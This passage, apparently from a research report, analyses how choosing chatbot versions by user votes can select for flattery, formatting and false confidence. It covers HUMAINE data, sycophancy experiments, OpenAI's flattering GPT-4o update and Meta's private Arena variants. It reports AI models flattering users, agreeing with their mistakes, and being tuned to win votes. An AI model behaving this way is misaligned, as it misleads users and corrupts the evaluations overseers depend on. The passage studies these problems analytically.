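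Random errors are less harmful because they have no consistent direction. Suppose every challenger is as good as the incumbent and equally likely to be one step more or one step less flattering. If voters ignore flattery, chance decides each round. After 26 rounds, the product will usually be within about four steps of where it started. Drifting twice as far takes four times as many rounds.

Suppose each vote has a 53% chance of going to the more flattering variant. With 101 votes per round, that variant wins 73% of the time. The product becomes about six steps more flattering in 26 rounds and about 24 steps in 104, because voters tend to favor flattery in every round. Collecting more votes per round makes this worse. With only one vote per round, the product would become less than one step more flattering in 26 rounds.

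Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, prove a similar result for preference training. When training pressure is weak, the average amount of any trait changes by approximately

*β* × Cov(trait, reward),

where *β* is the strength of the training and the covariance is taken over the original model's answers. If the reward is *wq* + *vs*, and quality and the artifact vary independently, then quality rises by *βw*Var(*q*) and the artifact by *βv*Var(*s*). Halving the spread in quality cuts the gain in quality to a quarter but leaves the gain in the artifact unchanged. Artifacts therefore matter more as the candidates become equally good.

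The researchers also tested public reward models on questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer. On roughly 30% to 40% of these questions, answers that agreed with the user's mistake scored higher on average than answers that corrected it. Generating several answers and keeping the highest-scoring one made agreement with the mistake more common on those questions and less common on the others. Selection can make a model more or less honest, depending on which answers score higher.

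### HUMAINE: what wins votes in 2026

To estimate the two weights, we need votes and separate measures of quality and flattery. Prolific's *The State of HUMAINE* provides both measures for votes collected up to June 2026. HUMAINE is a continuing study of how people experience AI, run by Prolific, which recruits research participants. Each participant talks to two anonymous models about a topic they choose. They then compare the models on task performance, communication style, fluidity of interaction, and trust and ethics, and choose an overall winner.

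The run covers 51 models, 23,707 people in the United Kingdom and the United States, and 50,769 decisive votes. *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (Petrova, Gordon and Blindow, 2026) describes the method on an earlier set of 28 models, with participants drawn from 22 demographic groups and results weighted to match census data. In that earlier set, people declared a tie 10% of the time when choosing an overall winner, but 65% of the time when judging trust, ethics and safety. Most votes therefore contain little information about which model is safer.

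Prolific first tried to predict each vote from features of the conversations, such as length, structure, hedging and flattery, along with quality scores from AI judges. Accuracy reached only about 66%. Having an AI judge read both conversations and pick the winner, even with the voter's past reasoning, changed accuracy by only about a percentage point. Close calls account for much of the error, since the measured gap in quality was more than twice as large when one model clearly won than when the vote was close.

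The other 34% could be noise or something real that nobody measured. In the small repeat test described earlier, people were about as consistent as a judge who errs one time in five. A perfect predictor of that judge's real preferences would match 80% of the judge's votes. If HUMAINE voters are similar, noise doesn't explain all of the 34%, but Prolific has not yet asked them to repeat their comparisons.

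The next analysis estimated how much each feature changes the odds of winning:

| Feature | Odds ratio, all votes pooled | Odds ratio, within models |
|---|---|---|
| Substance (achieving the user's goal) | 1.49 | 1.28 |
| Flattery | 1.33 | 1.12 |
| Length | 0.94 | 0.96 |

Each ratio is for an advantage of one standard deviation, roughly the typical difference between the two conversations being compared. The right-hand column also accounts for each model's overall strength. In an otherwise even contest, a conversation with one standard deviation more substance wins 56% of votes, compared with 53% for the same advantage in flattery and 49% for the same advantage in length.

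Prolific attributes about 60% of the pooled effect of flattery to weak models that happen to be flattering. But the pooled ratio is higher than the within-model ratio, and it should be lower if flattering models were generally weak, so the reason for the gap is unclear.

These ratios come from observational data, so they don't measure the effect of changing an answer. Flattering answers may differ from others in ways that nobody scored. AI judges scored the features, and they may mistake warmth for flattery or a satisfied user for a good answer. Random scoring errors would make a feature look less influential than it is. Still, flattery had almost no correlation with substance (0.04), and its estimated effect did not change when the analysis controlled for substance.

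### Close contests and styles of judging

Prolific found that wins by the more effective answer that didn't rely on length or flattery were about 2.5 times as common as wins by a less effective answer that was longer or more flattering. However, the share of contests decided on surface features has risen from 6.6% toward 9%. Prolific attributes this to more of the models now being close in quality.

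The quality-plus-artifact model predicts such a rise. Take the within-model ratios, so that *w* = ln 1.28 = 0.247 and *v* = ln 1.12 = 0.113. Suppose differences in substance and flattery are independent and normally distributed, and enough people vote for the more popular variant to win every time. If the typical difference in flattery stays at one standard deviation, the results are:

| Typical difference in substance | Winner has more substance | Winner is more flattering |
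|---|---|---|
| 1 standard deviation | 86% | 64% |
| ½ | 76% | 74% |
| ¼ | 66% | 84% |
| none | – | 100% |

Between similar builds of one chatbot, flattery could therefore decide more contests than it does in HUMAINE.

Voters also decide in different ways. In about 42% of decisive votes, the ratings on the four dimensions almost entirely favored the overall winner. In 41%, one or more dimensions decided the vote and the rest were tied. In the remaining 17%, the voter chose a model despite rating it worse on at least one dimension. People were 2.7 times as likely as chance to repeat their pattern in another comparison, whereas age, country, education and ethnicity explained only about 1% of the differences in how people judge.

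For the most compared pairs of models, a model's share of the votes differed by 25 to 40 percentage points between these styles of judging. Prolific identified each style from the same ratings that accompanied the vote, so the difference doesn't show that a developer could predict votes by sorting people beforehand. An ordinary win rate counts every vote the same, but equal votes can reflect unequal satisfaction. When people rated how likely they were to use the winner again on a scale from 1 to 5, they averaged 4.52 when the dimensions agreed and 4.27 when they had overruled one.

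### Ten steps of flattery

With the within-model ratios, a challenger that gains one standard deviation of flattery still wins most votes if it loses less than

0.113/0.247 = 0.46

standard deviations of substance. Suppose it loses 0.3. Its log odds against the incumbent are 0.113 − 0.3 × 0.247 = 0.039, which gives it 51% of the votes. A developer keeps ten such challengers in a row:

| Successful steps | Change in flattery | Change in substance | Votes against the original |
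|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +1 | −0.3 | 51% |
| 5 | +5 | −1.5 | 55% |
| 10 | +10 | −3 | 60% |

The final variant is far worse than the original but still beats it with 60% of the votes. It would get only 32% if the two were equally flattering. Comparing the newest variant with the original would have exposed the drift in Subject 1's gambles, but here the worse variant wins that comparison too, because flattery also affects those votes.

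A challenger with a 51% chance of winning each vote would win a 101-vote round about 58% of the time, so the developer would need about 17 such challengers to get ten winners. A larger problem is that the example assumes the tenth step of flattery helps as much as the first. HUMAINE's ratios describe typical differences between conversations, so they can't justify extrapolating that far.

### What used to win: length, formatting and confidence

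Before HUMAINE, length was the best-known artifact. *WorldPM* (2025), a study of preference models, compared controls for length and for markdown formatting, such as headings, lists and bold text, and found that length had the larger influence.

Training data also shows a preference for formatting. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) examined 2,500 comparisons from a collection used to train several reward models. When only one of two answers contained a list, people had chosen it 65.5% of the time. The preference was stronger in the reward models, which scored the structured version higher 89.5% of the time when the researchers rewrote answers to add structure.

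*Critical or Compliant?* (2025) cites several earlier studies in which a confident tone also increased trust, even in wrong answers. Its own experiment isolates this effect by changing only the wording, for example from "might" to "definitely". In HUMAINE, answers whose stated certainty matched the evidence one standard deviation better had slightly lower odds of winning (an odds ratio of 0.91), which suggests that confidence still helps.

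Shapira and colleagues cite a 2024 analysis which found that people were also more likely to prefer answers that matched the user's beliefs, even after the researchers controlled for truthfulness.

Of these features, only length no longer wins in HUMAINE, perhaps partly because most answers are now long enough. In *What Wins a Vote?*, Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026) studied about 137,000 votes from Compar:IA, a chatbot arena run by the French government. A one-standard-deviation advantage in length went with 44.6% higher odds of winning among shorter answers, but only 6.3% higher odds among longer ones. HUMAINE participants often complained about walls of text. They also had whole conversations with each model, so they had to read one long answer after another from a wordy model.

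The two studies may also measure different things. Zilinskas and colleagues counted tokens, the word fragments that language models process, while AI judges rated verbosity in HUMAINE. A judge may not call a long answer verbose if the length is needed. Only about 15% of HUMAINE winners were rated more verbose than the loser. The odds ratio was so close to 1 that the losers can't have been rated more verbose much more often, so most pairs probably tied. The HUMAINE result is therefore good evidence that padding no longer wins votes, but weaker evidence about the effect of length.

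### Experiments that change one feature

Experiments can separate the effect of flattery from the effects of features that usually accompany it. Bharadwaj and colleagues had a language model rewrite answers to exaggerate one feature at a time. They then rewrote the results without that feature, so that both versions had been through the same process. People chose the flattering version about half the time, while three commercial AI judges chose it about 75% to 85% of the time. A developer who replaces human voters with AI judges could therefore select for flattery that people don't prefer. However, the judges were 2025 models or older, and there were only 100 pairs per feature.

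People respond more to flattery when they discuss their own problems. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues had 500 people discuss a personal situation with three versions of the same model. One version affirmed the user's views, one challenged them and one stayed neutral, and all three had the same instructions on tone and formatting. The affirming version was the first choice of 54.6% of participants, compared with 33% expected by chance. Those who chose it were more likely to say it understood them best, but no more likely to say it gave the most useful advice.

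Two other experiments suggest that the effect levels off. In both, researchers changed a chatbot's instructions to make it more or less agreeable than its default:

- Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, assigned 200 people to one of four versions of a chatbot to discuss policy questions. The version told to put accuracy before agreement scored 3.76 out of 5 for satisfaction, against 4.41 for the default. Two versions told to be more agreeable scored no higher than the default.
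- Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, gave 1,500 people advice on choices such as investments and charitable giving. They rated a more sycophantic chatbot 0.07 points less useful than the default, and were 1.5 percentage points less likely to want it again.

Naveed and Fain's instructions also affected warmth and tone, so people may have disliked how the accurate version disagreed rather than the disagreement itself. Still, the results of the two experiments are consistent with preference rising as a cold chatbot becomes friendlier, then flattening or falling. In that case, the first of the ten steps might win, but most of the later ones would not.

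This may be why chatbots have not become ever more flattering. Conlon and Schwardmann tested 102 models and found no significant trend since 2024, and Prolific found almost no correlation between flattery and how recently a model had joined the study. Developers may also be trying to reduce flattery. But a default near the top of the curve can still be too flattering, and selection by votes would then keep it there.

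The largest effect in any of these experiments came from how answers were displayed. When a model on Compar:IA had already answered a prompt, the site chose at random between generating a new answer, which appeared word by word, and showing the stored one at once. *Worth the Wait?* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) compares 265 texts that visitors had seen both ways. The same text won 57% of its decisive votes when it appeared gradually and 29% when it appeared at once. Voters also called it less complete and more often incorrect when it appeared at once. If a developer saved money by showing the incumbent's stored answers against the challenger's live ones, an equally good challenger would win easily.

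### Controlling for style

Since 2024, arenas have tried to remove such effects statistically. Style control adds the differences in style to the Bradley–Terry model:

log(*P*/(1 − *P*)) = *r*(A) − *r*(B) + *γ*Δ*f*.

Here Δ*f* is the difference in a feature such as length, *γ* is its estimated weight, and *r* is each model's score after removing the feature's estimated effect. With several features, each gets its own term. When *VisionArena* (2024) applied the method to votes on models that answer questions about images, some models fell sharply in the ranking, and the rankings for image captions changed a great deal.

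If the developer in the ten-step example knew the weight of flattery, style control would stop the drift at the first step. Without the 0.113 that flattery adds, the challenger's log odds are −0.074, or 48% of the votes, so the incumbent stays.

In practice, developers have to estimate that weight. If every answer from the challenger is flattering and none from the incumbent is, developers can't separate the effect of flattery on votes from the effect of any other difference between the two. They need answers that vary in flattery within each variant, or an experiment that changes flattery alone. They can also control only for features they have identified, so selection can still favor artifacts that nobody has thought to measure.

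Rankings in the French data depend heavily on which features are controlled for. When Zilinskas and colleagues controlled for formatting, length, readability, vocabulary and sentence structure, 36 of 116 models moved by at least ten places. The site's live leaderboard controls only for length and formatting. In July 2026, those controls moved GPT-5.3 from 47th to first and Mistral Medium from second to 28th.

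The researchers found no evidence that those changes made the ranking more accurate. They compared the rankings with seven tests of ability that don't rely on votes. Controlling for formatting slightly lowered the agreement with all seven, though none of the differences was statistically clear. Good models may format their answers more carefully, in which case style control removes credit for part of what makes them good.

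### Blinding, delay and accuracy checks

Voters still see flattery and formatting when the models' names are hidden. A developer can remove differences in markup and delivery by showing both answers in the same layout and at the same speed, but removing flattery or false confidence requires rewriting the text.

Waiting before asking for a judgment helps only if people learn something in the meantime. *When Should I Trust This?* (2026) describes an experiment in which labels showed how confident a chatbot was. High confidence slightly raised people's ratings of trust and accuracy before they knew whether the answer was right. Once they found out, trust fell more sharply after a confident wrong answer than after a hesitant correct one. A vote taken after people learn whether the answer was right could therefore penalize false confidence.

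The same remedy seems weaker against flattery, because users may never get a clear correction. Ibrahim and colleagues also followed 1,364 people for three weeks, most of whom discussed personal topics with an assigned chatbot. Users of the affirming version kept rating their conversations as more helpful than users of the neutral version did, and felt increasingly understood. But they ended up slightly less satisfied with their real social interactions, at 5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale. A later vote on the chatbot would probably not have revealed this effect, which the researchers found only because they asked about social interactions too.

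Accuracy tests don't depend on what users like, but they have to test the right behavior. On ordinary knowledge questions, the four versions that Naveed and Fain compared were almost equally accurate, at 53% to 54%. When a simulated user repeatedly pushed for a wrong answer, accuracy ranged from 8.7% for the most agreeable version to 81.9% for the one told to put accuracy first, with the default at 59.6%. A developer who ran only the first test would have concluded that agreeableness didn't reduce accuracy.

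A developer who accepts any challenger whose accuracy is only slightly below the incumbent's can accept ten small losses in a row. In the ten-step example, every step would pass a limit of 0.4 standard deviations per round, but the second step would fail if the same limit were measured from the original variant.

Developers who use reward models can also correct the scores directly. Shapira and colleagues derive how large a penalty on agreeing with false beliefs must be to prevent training from making the model more sycophantic. Applying the penalty requires a reliable detector of such agreement, and training could exploit the detector's mistakes. Bharadwaj and colleagues instead trained reward models on extra examples in which the answer with the artifact loses. On average, the models' disagreement with human majorities fell from 39.4% to 32.5% of cases. For flattery, however, it rose from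 40.6% to 44.4%, because the reward models had already favored flattery less than people did.

### When style is what people want

All of these remedies face the objection that style can be part of quality. Bold text helps a reader find the main point, and a list can make instructions easier to follow. Zilinskas and colleagues cite a review of 103 studies in which visual cues of this kind improved learning on average. When formatting helps readers in this way, removing its effect from the votes would discard a real and useful preference.

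The objection also applies to some of what the studies call flattery. A person who describes a bad day may want to feel understood more than to hear new perspectives. Warmth that makes the answer better for that person is not an artifact by the definition used here. The same warm reply could be an artifact for someone deciding whether to sign a contract, so penalizing warmth equally across all users and requests would be wrong for many of them.

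Zilinskas and colleagues recommend publishing the raw and adjusted rankings side by side so readers can see how much the results depend on style. But a developer running winner-stays selection can act on only one ranking. If the challenger wins the raw vote and loses the adjusted one, the developer has to decide whether the feature behind the difference helps users. The developer can get evidence that more votes can't provide by changing only that feature and measuring what users get done or whether they end up with correct beliefs.

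## Two documented cases of selecting chatbots by user votes

Developers rarely publish how they chose between versions of a chatbot. Two cases from spring 2025 are documented because OpenAI had to explain a failed update and outside researchers investigated how companies were testing models on Chatbot Arena. OpenAI replaced its incumbent with a challenger that users preferred, which is close to winner-stays selection. Companies on Chatbot Arena instead tested many variants at once and were free to publish only the best.

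### How OpenAI chose a flattering GPT-4o

*What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) draws on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. It describes how the company picked the next version of GPT-4o, which was ChatGPT's default model in April 2025. Engineers made many candidates with slightly different training recipes. OpenAI kept the handful that scored highest on tests of intelligence and safety, and tried those on some of its users in A/B tests. A candidate called HH did best. According to four employees, users preferred its answers and were more likely to come back to it daily.

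According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), such tests measure thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, choices between two answers side by side, and patterns of use. The company's automated tests of HH also looked good.

The objection came from Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, which talks to each candidate before release. Its members thought HH was too eager to keep the conversation going and validated the user too much. Three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy, whereas OpenAI writes that its testers never explicitly flagged sycophancy and that some felt the model was "slightly off". OpenAI had no sycophancy test in its release process, and it released HH because the users who tried it had liked it.

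The rollout finished on Friday, April 25. Users quickly complained that ChatGPT was calling them geniuses and praising bad ideas, including a "soggy cereal cafe". By Sunday OpenAI had decided to withdraw HH. It changed the model's standing instructions that night, and on Monday it began restoring GG, the version from late March.

### What the user tests rewarded

HH's training introduced several changes, including a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check.

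User approval therefore shaped the candidate during training, and the A/B tests then measured much the same kind of approval. A model that has learned to win approval by flattery will probably do well on such tests, so they were a weak check on the training.

This is probably a case of selection for a comparison artifact. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* defines sycophancy similarly, as exploiting evaluators' quirks to look better without improving the answers. But OpenAI has not published an experiment that isolates flattery as the reason HH won. The update also included memory changes and fresher data, and the flattery experiments described earlier found mixed effects on people's preferences. The complaints also don't show that HH would have lost a vote, because they came from the most vocal users.

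Chance is a less likely explanation. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, so a test on one user in 10,000 would have included 50,000 people. A larger test would probably have made OpenAI more confident in the same choice.

In that first statement, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. However, HH also did well on daily return visits, which reflect more than a user's immediate reaction to an answer. Return visits are also a flawed measure, because people may come back to something that isn't good for them. In a month-long study of 981 people by OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, the heaviest users had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. Their heavy use may have been a result of their difficulties rather than the cause, but either way it was not a sign that they were doing well.

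OpenAI's switch from GG to HH and back to GG was not a preference cycle. A cycle needs at least three variants, and OpenAI restored GG by its own decision, not because GG had beaten HH in a vote.

GG had the problem too. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that "the last couple of" updates had made the chatbot too sycophantic, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries count GG among them. OpenAI kept GG because going back further would have meant losing gains in math, science and coding. If the chatbot had started becoming more sycophantic before HH, comparing HH with GG could show only the latest part of that change.

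### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI promised to treat problems such as deception or a bad personality as reasons to block a release, "even when metrics like A/B testing look good", so it could reject a challenger that users prefer to the current model. It also said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process, give hands-on testing more weight, and sometimes let volunteers try a model before launch.

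The veto has to withstand commercial pressure. In August 2025 OpenAI released GPT-5, which validated users less and pushed back against delusional thinking. Some users found it cold. In October Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told employees that the safer version wasn't connecting with users and declared a "Code Orange". One goal in an accompanying memo was to raise daily users by 5% before the end of the year. By late November, users could choose a friendlier personality for the chatbot.

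OpenAI's handling of this trade-off was still under investigation in 2026. Tech Times' *ChatGPT Faces 42-State Probe* (2026) reports that 42 state attorneys general subpoenaed the company on June 12 for records on sycophancy, user retention and other subjects. Those records could show how much weight OpenAI now gives retention when choosing between versions.

### Private variants on Chatbot Arena

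Chatbot Arena let companies test unreleased models under codenames, see the scores, and decide which model to release. To find out how often companies did this, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, collected 5,864 battles from the site from January to March 2025 and asked the anonymous models who had made them. They identified 27 private variants from Meta, ten from Google and seven from Amazon. Meta's total was 43 when Arena's separate leaderboard for vision models was included.

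These counts rely on the models' descriptions of themselves, and the researchers couldn't identify another 14 models. Meta's count was also likely to be high in this period because the company was about to release its Llama 4 models. Several of the researchers had submitted their own models to the leaderboard through Cohere, a smaller AI company, as they disclose in the paper.

Testing many variants gives a company more data, since each variant receives users' prompts. Cohere's share of prompts rose from 5.9% with one variant to 19.4% with three. It also lets the company publish only its highest score, and the highest of several noisy scores is too high on average.

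### The best of 27 equal variants

Suppose a company tests 27 variants that are all equally good. Each gets 3,000 votes against opponents of the same strength, so its true share of the votes is 50%. The standard error of the measured share, which is the typical size of a chance error, is

√(0.5 × 0.5/3,000) = 0.91 percentage points.

On Arena's scale, where a 400-point lead means odds of ten to one, this is about 6.3 points. Any one variant has only a 2.3% chance of scoring at least two standard errors too high. But the chance that at least one of the 27 does so is

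1 − 0.9772²⁷ = 46%.

On average, the top variant's measured score is 2.0 standard errors above its true score, so the company can expect to publish a score about 13 points too high. That is equivalent to getting 51.8% of the votes instead of 50%. A 95% confidence interval calculated for a single test doesn't account for the other 26. It extends about two standard errors either way, so the true score will typically be near the bottom of the published interval.

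With 1,000 votes per variant, the expected error would be about 22 points. More votes reduce it, whereas more variants increase it.

This kind of luck makes the score misleading without making the product worse. If all 27 variants are equally good, users lose nothing when the company releases the luckiest one. The misleading score harms anyone who relies on the ranking, as well as competitors that tested only one model.

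### How much of the gain is luck

Singh and colleagues estimated a larger effect. In their simulation, testing 20 variants raised the best score by about 50 points. Arena replied that the researchers had chosen the spread of the simulated scores arbitrarily. Arena estimated that private testing adds only about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes each.

Separating luck from real differences between variants removes most of this disagreement. For 50 identical variants, the formula Singh and colleagues use gives 17.7 points. This approximation overestimates for numbers this small, and the exact average is about 14, fairly close to Arena's 11. The 50-point figure comes from variants that differ, so part of the gain comes from finding one that voters like more.

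The size of that part depends on how much the variants differ. If their true scores follow a normal distribution, the real share of the winner's lead is the variance of the true scores divided by the variance of the measured scores. For 27 variants with 3,000 votes each, the results are:

| Standard deviation of true scores | Winner's average lead over the family's mean | Real part | Luck |
|---|---|---|---|
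| 0 points | 13 | 0 | 13 |
| 5 points | 16 | 6 | 10 |
| 20 points | 42 | 38 | 4 |

When the variants differ a lot, the company gains more from private testing, but a smaller share of the gain is luck. Arena considers this a benefit because it helps companies find their best models. Singh and colleagues object that a company with weaker models on average can then outrank one that submits a single model from a stronger family.

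But the 38 points are real only in that new Arena voters would also prefer the winner. If the variants differ mainly in flattery or formatting, private testing will reliably select the one whose style wins the most votes. Collecting more votes would remove the effect of luck but wouldn't fix that problem. Willison makes a similar point about Arena, where bulleted lists and answers of a particular length tend to do better.

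### Two tests on the live site

Singh and colleagues tested their argument on the real leaderboard by submitting two identical copies of a Cohere model, Aya-Vision-8B, without telling Arena. The copies scored 1,069 and 1,052, and four other models ranked between them.

Arena correctly objected that the confidence intervals overlap, so the scores are consistent with identical models. Each interval extends roughly 20 points either way, and two identical models would differ by 17 points or more about a quarter of the time. But the researchers' argument doesn't require an unusual gap. Ordinary noise was enough to separate one model from its copy by four places, and a company allowed to choose between the two scores would publish the higher one.

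They also submitted two different versions of a larger model, Aya-Vision-32B, both of which had done well in Cohere's own tests. These scored 1,097 and 1,059, with nine models between them. Chance would seldom produce such a gap, so voters probably did prefer the higher-scoring version. We can't tell from the test whether that version was more useful or just had a more popular style.

A third experiment, away from the live site, tested how much a company could gain by training on Arena data. Raising the share of this data in training from zero to 70% increased a model's win rate on ArenaHard, a test built from Arena prompts, from 23.5% to 49.9%. Accuracy on MMLU, a general knowledge test, stayed about the same (66.5% and 65.9%). This suggests that a model can get much better at Arena-style requests without knowing more. Arena points out that ArenaHard uses an AI judge and only 500 fixed prompts,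 so the result doesn't show how human voters would respond.

### The Llama 4 version that Meta didn't release

Meta released Llama 4 in April 2025 and advertised an Arena score of 1,417 for one of the models, Maverick. *The Leaderboard Illusion* reports that Meta tested 27 private variants before taking second place on the leaderboard with this score. According to Interconnects' *Llama 4*, Meta's announcement attributed the score to an "experimental chat version". Heise's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* reports that people testing the models then noticed that the experimental version wasn't the one Meta had released.

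Arena published more than 2,000 of the experimental model's battles and added the released version to the site. In a statement quoted by Willison, it said that Meta should have made clear that the experimental model was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". The released version ranked 32nd by April 12, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025). The Decoder adds that score differences between models are often marginal, so a fall of 30 places may exaggerate how much less people liked the released version.

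Luck could have contributed to the score of 1,417, but Singh and colleagues couldn't measure how much because they had no access to the private variants' scores. The tuning is better documented, and it shows that a company can optimize a model for Arena's voters. Some voters may still have had good reason to prefer the tuned model, such as wanting a more conversational chat partner. But developers who downloaded Llama 4 because of its rank were misled, because they got a different model from the one that earned it.

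### Rankings that change hands without a cycle

The top-ranked model on the leaderboard sometimes changes within days. In November 2024, a Google model took first place on the 14th, an OpenAI model on the 20th and another Google model on the 21st. Singh and colleagues see this as a sign that companies were testing several variants in parallel.

Three different models took the lead in turn, each with a higher Bradley–Terry score than the one before. A ranking by such scores can't contain a cycle, even though these changes of leader could look like the rotation that a cycle produces. Evidence of cycles has to come from votes between particular pairs, like the Arena results discussed earlier, and neither the private tests nor the Llama 4 episode provides any.

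Private testing could also hide a cycle. The three variants in the running example tie on such scores when every pair meets equally often. If they also did equally well against outside models, the company's choice of which one to release would depend on luck.

### Arena's rules after the dispute

Arena denied giving large companies special treatment. It said that it had published its policy on unreleased models in March 2024 and that any company could test as many variants as the site had room for. It said it had tested nine for Cohere since January 2025. It also promised that if a company had tested more than ten models in parallel, it would mark the released model's score as provisional until 2,000 new votes had come in after release.

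New votes help because they don't depend on the choice of winner. If Arena pools 2,000 new votes with the original 3,000, the expected 13-point error in the example falls to about eight. A score based only on the new votes would have no such error.

Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, dated April 30, 2026, extends this rule to every model that a company tested anonymously before release, but doesn't specify a number of new votes. A later version, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, keeps the rule. Companies can still test several variants, get the results privately and withdraw a model before its test is complete. Singh and colleagues had recommended publishing every private score and setting a strict limit on variants, such as three at a time, but the rules require neither.

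The rules are stricter about swapping models. A company that wants a leaderboard score before general release must confirm in writing that the tested model is identical to the one it will release. If the two turn out to differ, Arena removes the model until it can retest it.

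## Models and selection rules that allow for cycles

Arena gives each AI model a single score, so its leaderboard can't show a cycle however many votes it collects. A statistical model that can represent a cycle has to describe pairs of variants as well as single variants. Developers who find a cycle also need a rule for choosing a variant when every variant loses to at least one other.

### Preference as a property of a pair

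The usual utility function assigns each option its own value. The mathematician Peter Fishburn replaced it with a function φ(*x*, *y*) that measures how strongly a person prefers *x* to *y*. A positive value means the person prefers *x*, and zero means indifference. The function must be skew-symmetric, so that φ(*y*, *x*) = −φ(*x*, *y*), but otherwise the values for different pairs can be independent of one another.

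Gilbert, Ouaguenouni and Spanjaard, in *Learning and Optimizing with an SSB Representation of Intransitive Preferences on Sets*, give an example of why this freedom is useful. A child is indifferent between a pony and a bicycle. The child prefers a bicycle with a bell to one without, but is still indifferent between the pony and the bicycle with the bell. No set of values for single gifts fits all three judgments. Fishburn's function fits them by giving a positive value to the bicycle with a bell over the one without, and zero to both comparisons with the pony.

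For the three chatbots, let φ(X, Y) be the probability that X beats Y, minus one half. Then φ(A, B), φ(B, C) and φ(C, A) are all 0.1, and the cycle causes no contradiction.

Fishburn designed his function to compare lotteries. If one lottery gives option *i* with probability *p*ᵢ and another gives option *j* with probability *q*ⱼ, the preference for the first is the average of φ over all pairs of outcomes:

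φ(*p*, *q*) = Σ *p*ᵢ*q*ⱼφ(*i*, *j*).

This makes it possible to compare a single chatbot with a random mixture of chatbots, which will matter for choosing a winner.

### Three chatbots on a circle

A table of φ covers only the options already in it, but a chatbot keeps writing new answers. In *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) therefore train a language model to turn each answer into a vector, a short list of numbers. They then calculate preferences from the vectors, an approach they call the General Preference Model.

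With two numbers per answer, each answer is a point on a plane. The log odds that *x* beats *y* are

*L*ₓ*L*ᵧ sin(*θ*ᵧ − *θ*ₓ),

where *L* is a point's distance from the center and *θ* is its angle, measured counterclockwise. Swapping *x* and *y* changes only the sign, so the function is skew-symmetric.

Place A at 0°, B at 120° and C at 240°, each at a distance of 0.684 from the center. The log odds that A beats B are

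0.684² × sin 120° = 0.468 × 0.866 = 0.405,

and the logistic function turns this into a win probability of 60%. B is also 120° behind C, and another 120° leads from C back to A, so B beats C and C beats A with 60% too. These three points reproduce the whole preference matrix.

The Bradley–Terry model is a special case. If every answer has the form (*r*, 1), the formula reduces to the difference between the two values of *r*. All the points then lie on a straight line to one side of the center, so they cannot form a cycle, which needs points on all sides of the center.

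Two numbers per answer cannot represent some preferences. An answer beats only those less than half a turn counterclockwise from it, so no answer can beat all three chatbots. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* proves that representing a cycle with a Condorcet winner above it, the pattern in several of the datasets described earlier, takes at least four numbers per answer. With enough numbers, the General Preference Model can reproduce any preference matrix.

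The General Preference Model also needs less computation than some other models that allow cycles, because it processes each answer only once. Those other models process two answers together, so comparing every pair of ten answers takes 45 passes, and the prediction can change with the order of the two answers.

Zhang and colleagues tested the model on artificial cycles, which they built from a public set of rated answers by judging each pair on a different quality. The model predicted 100% of the preferences correctly, compared with 50% to 63% for a Bradley–Terry model, which gives each answer a single score and so can match at most two of the three results in a cycle. The test shows that the model can learn a clean cycle from data, but not that people's votes contain one.

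### Splitting a matrix into scores and a cycle

Any table of log odds between variants is the sum of a score part and a cyclic part. Each variant's score is its average log odds against the whole set, counting zero against itself. For each pair, the score part is the difference between the two variants' scores, and the cyclic part is the remainder.

In the earlier case, A beats B, B beats C and A beats C, each with 60% of the votes. The scores are 0.27 for A, 0 for B and −0.27 for C.

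| | Log odds | Score part | Cyclic part |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 0.405 | 0.27 | 0.135 |
| B over C | 0.405 | 0.27 | 0.135 |
| C over A | −0.405 | −0.54 | 0.135 |

The table has a cyclic part because A beats C by less than the scores predict. In the running example, all three scores are zero, so the cyclic part is the entire table. A majority cycle appears only if the cyclic part is large enough to outweigh a difference in scores.

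*Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* proves that this split is unique for a given set of options with equal weights. But the split can change when the set does, as when adding a copy of A broke the tie between the three chatbots' Bradley–Terry scores.

### Does the cyclic part capture preferences or noise?

In May 2026, *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* introduced a hybrid model that learns both parts. It gives each answer a score and a vector, then adds the difference in scores to the cyclic term from the vectors. The researchers trained it on about 80,000 comparisons from a public collection called Skywork. They trained a Bradley–Terry model and the General Preference Model on the same data and tested all three on RewardBench 2, where a model has to pick the best of four answers. These are the average scores:

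| Base model | Bradley–Terry | General Preference Model, best version | Hybrid, best version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B | 55.93% | 56.40% | 57.63% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 70.10% | 70.08% | 70.95% |

The hybrid leads the better baseline by 1.23 and 0.85 points. There are several reasons to doubt that it gained this lead by capturing cyclic preferences.

RewardBench 2 mostly tests whether a model prefers good answers to bad ones, and a single score is enough for that. The researchers emphasize a category in which several answers are equally valid. With Llama, the hybrid scored 74.51% in this category and both baselines scored 73.53%. Those percentages fit a set of 102 questions, so the lead amounts to one question.

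Design changes also moved the results by about as much as the hybrid's lead. The researchers expected the model to get worse when they let vector length vary, but in one Llama version the average rose from 70.67% to 71.25%, higher than any result in the table.

The term meant to capture cycles is purely cyclic only if the vectors average to zero. In the Gemma version they averaged (0.13, −0.51), so the term may also capture part of the ordinary quality ranking, as the researchers acknowledge.

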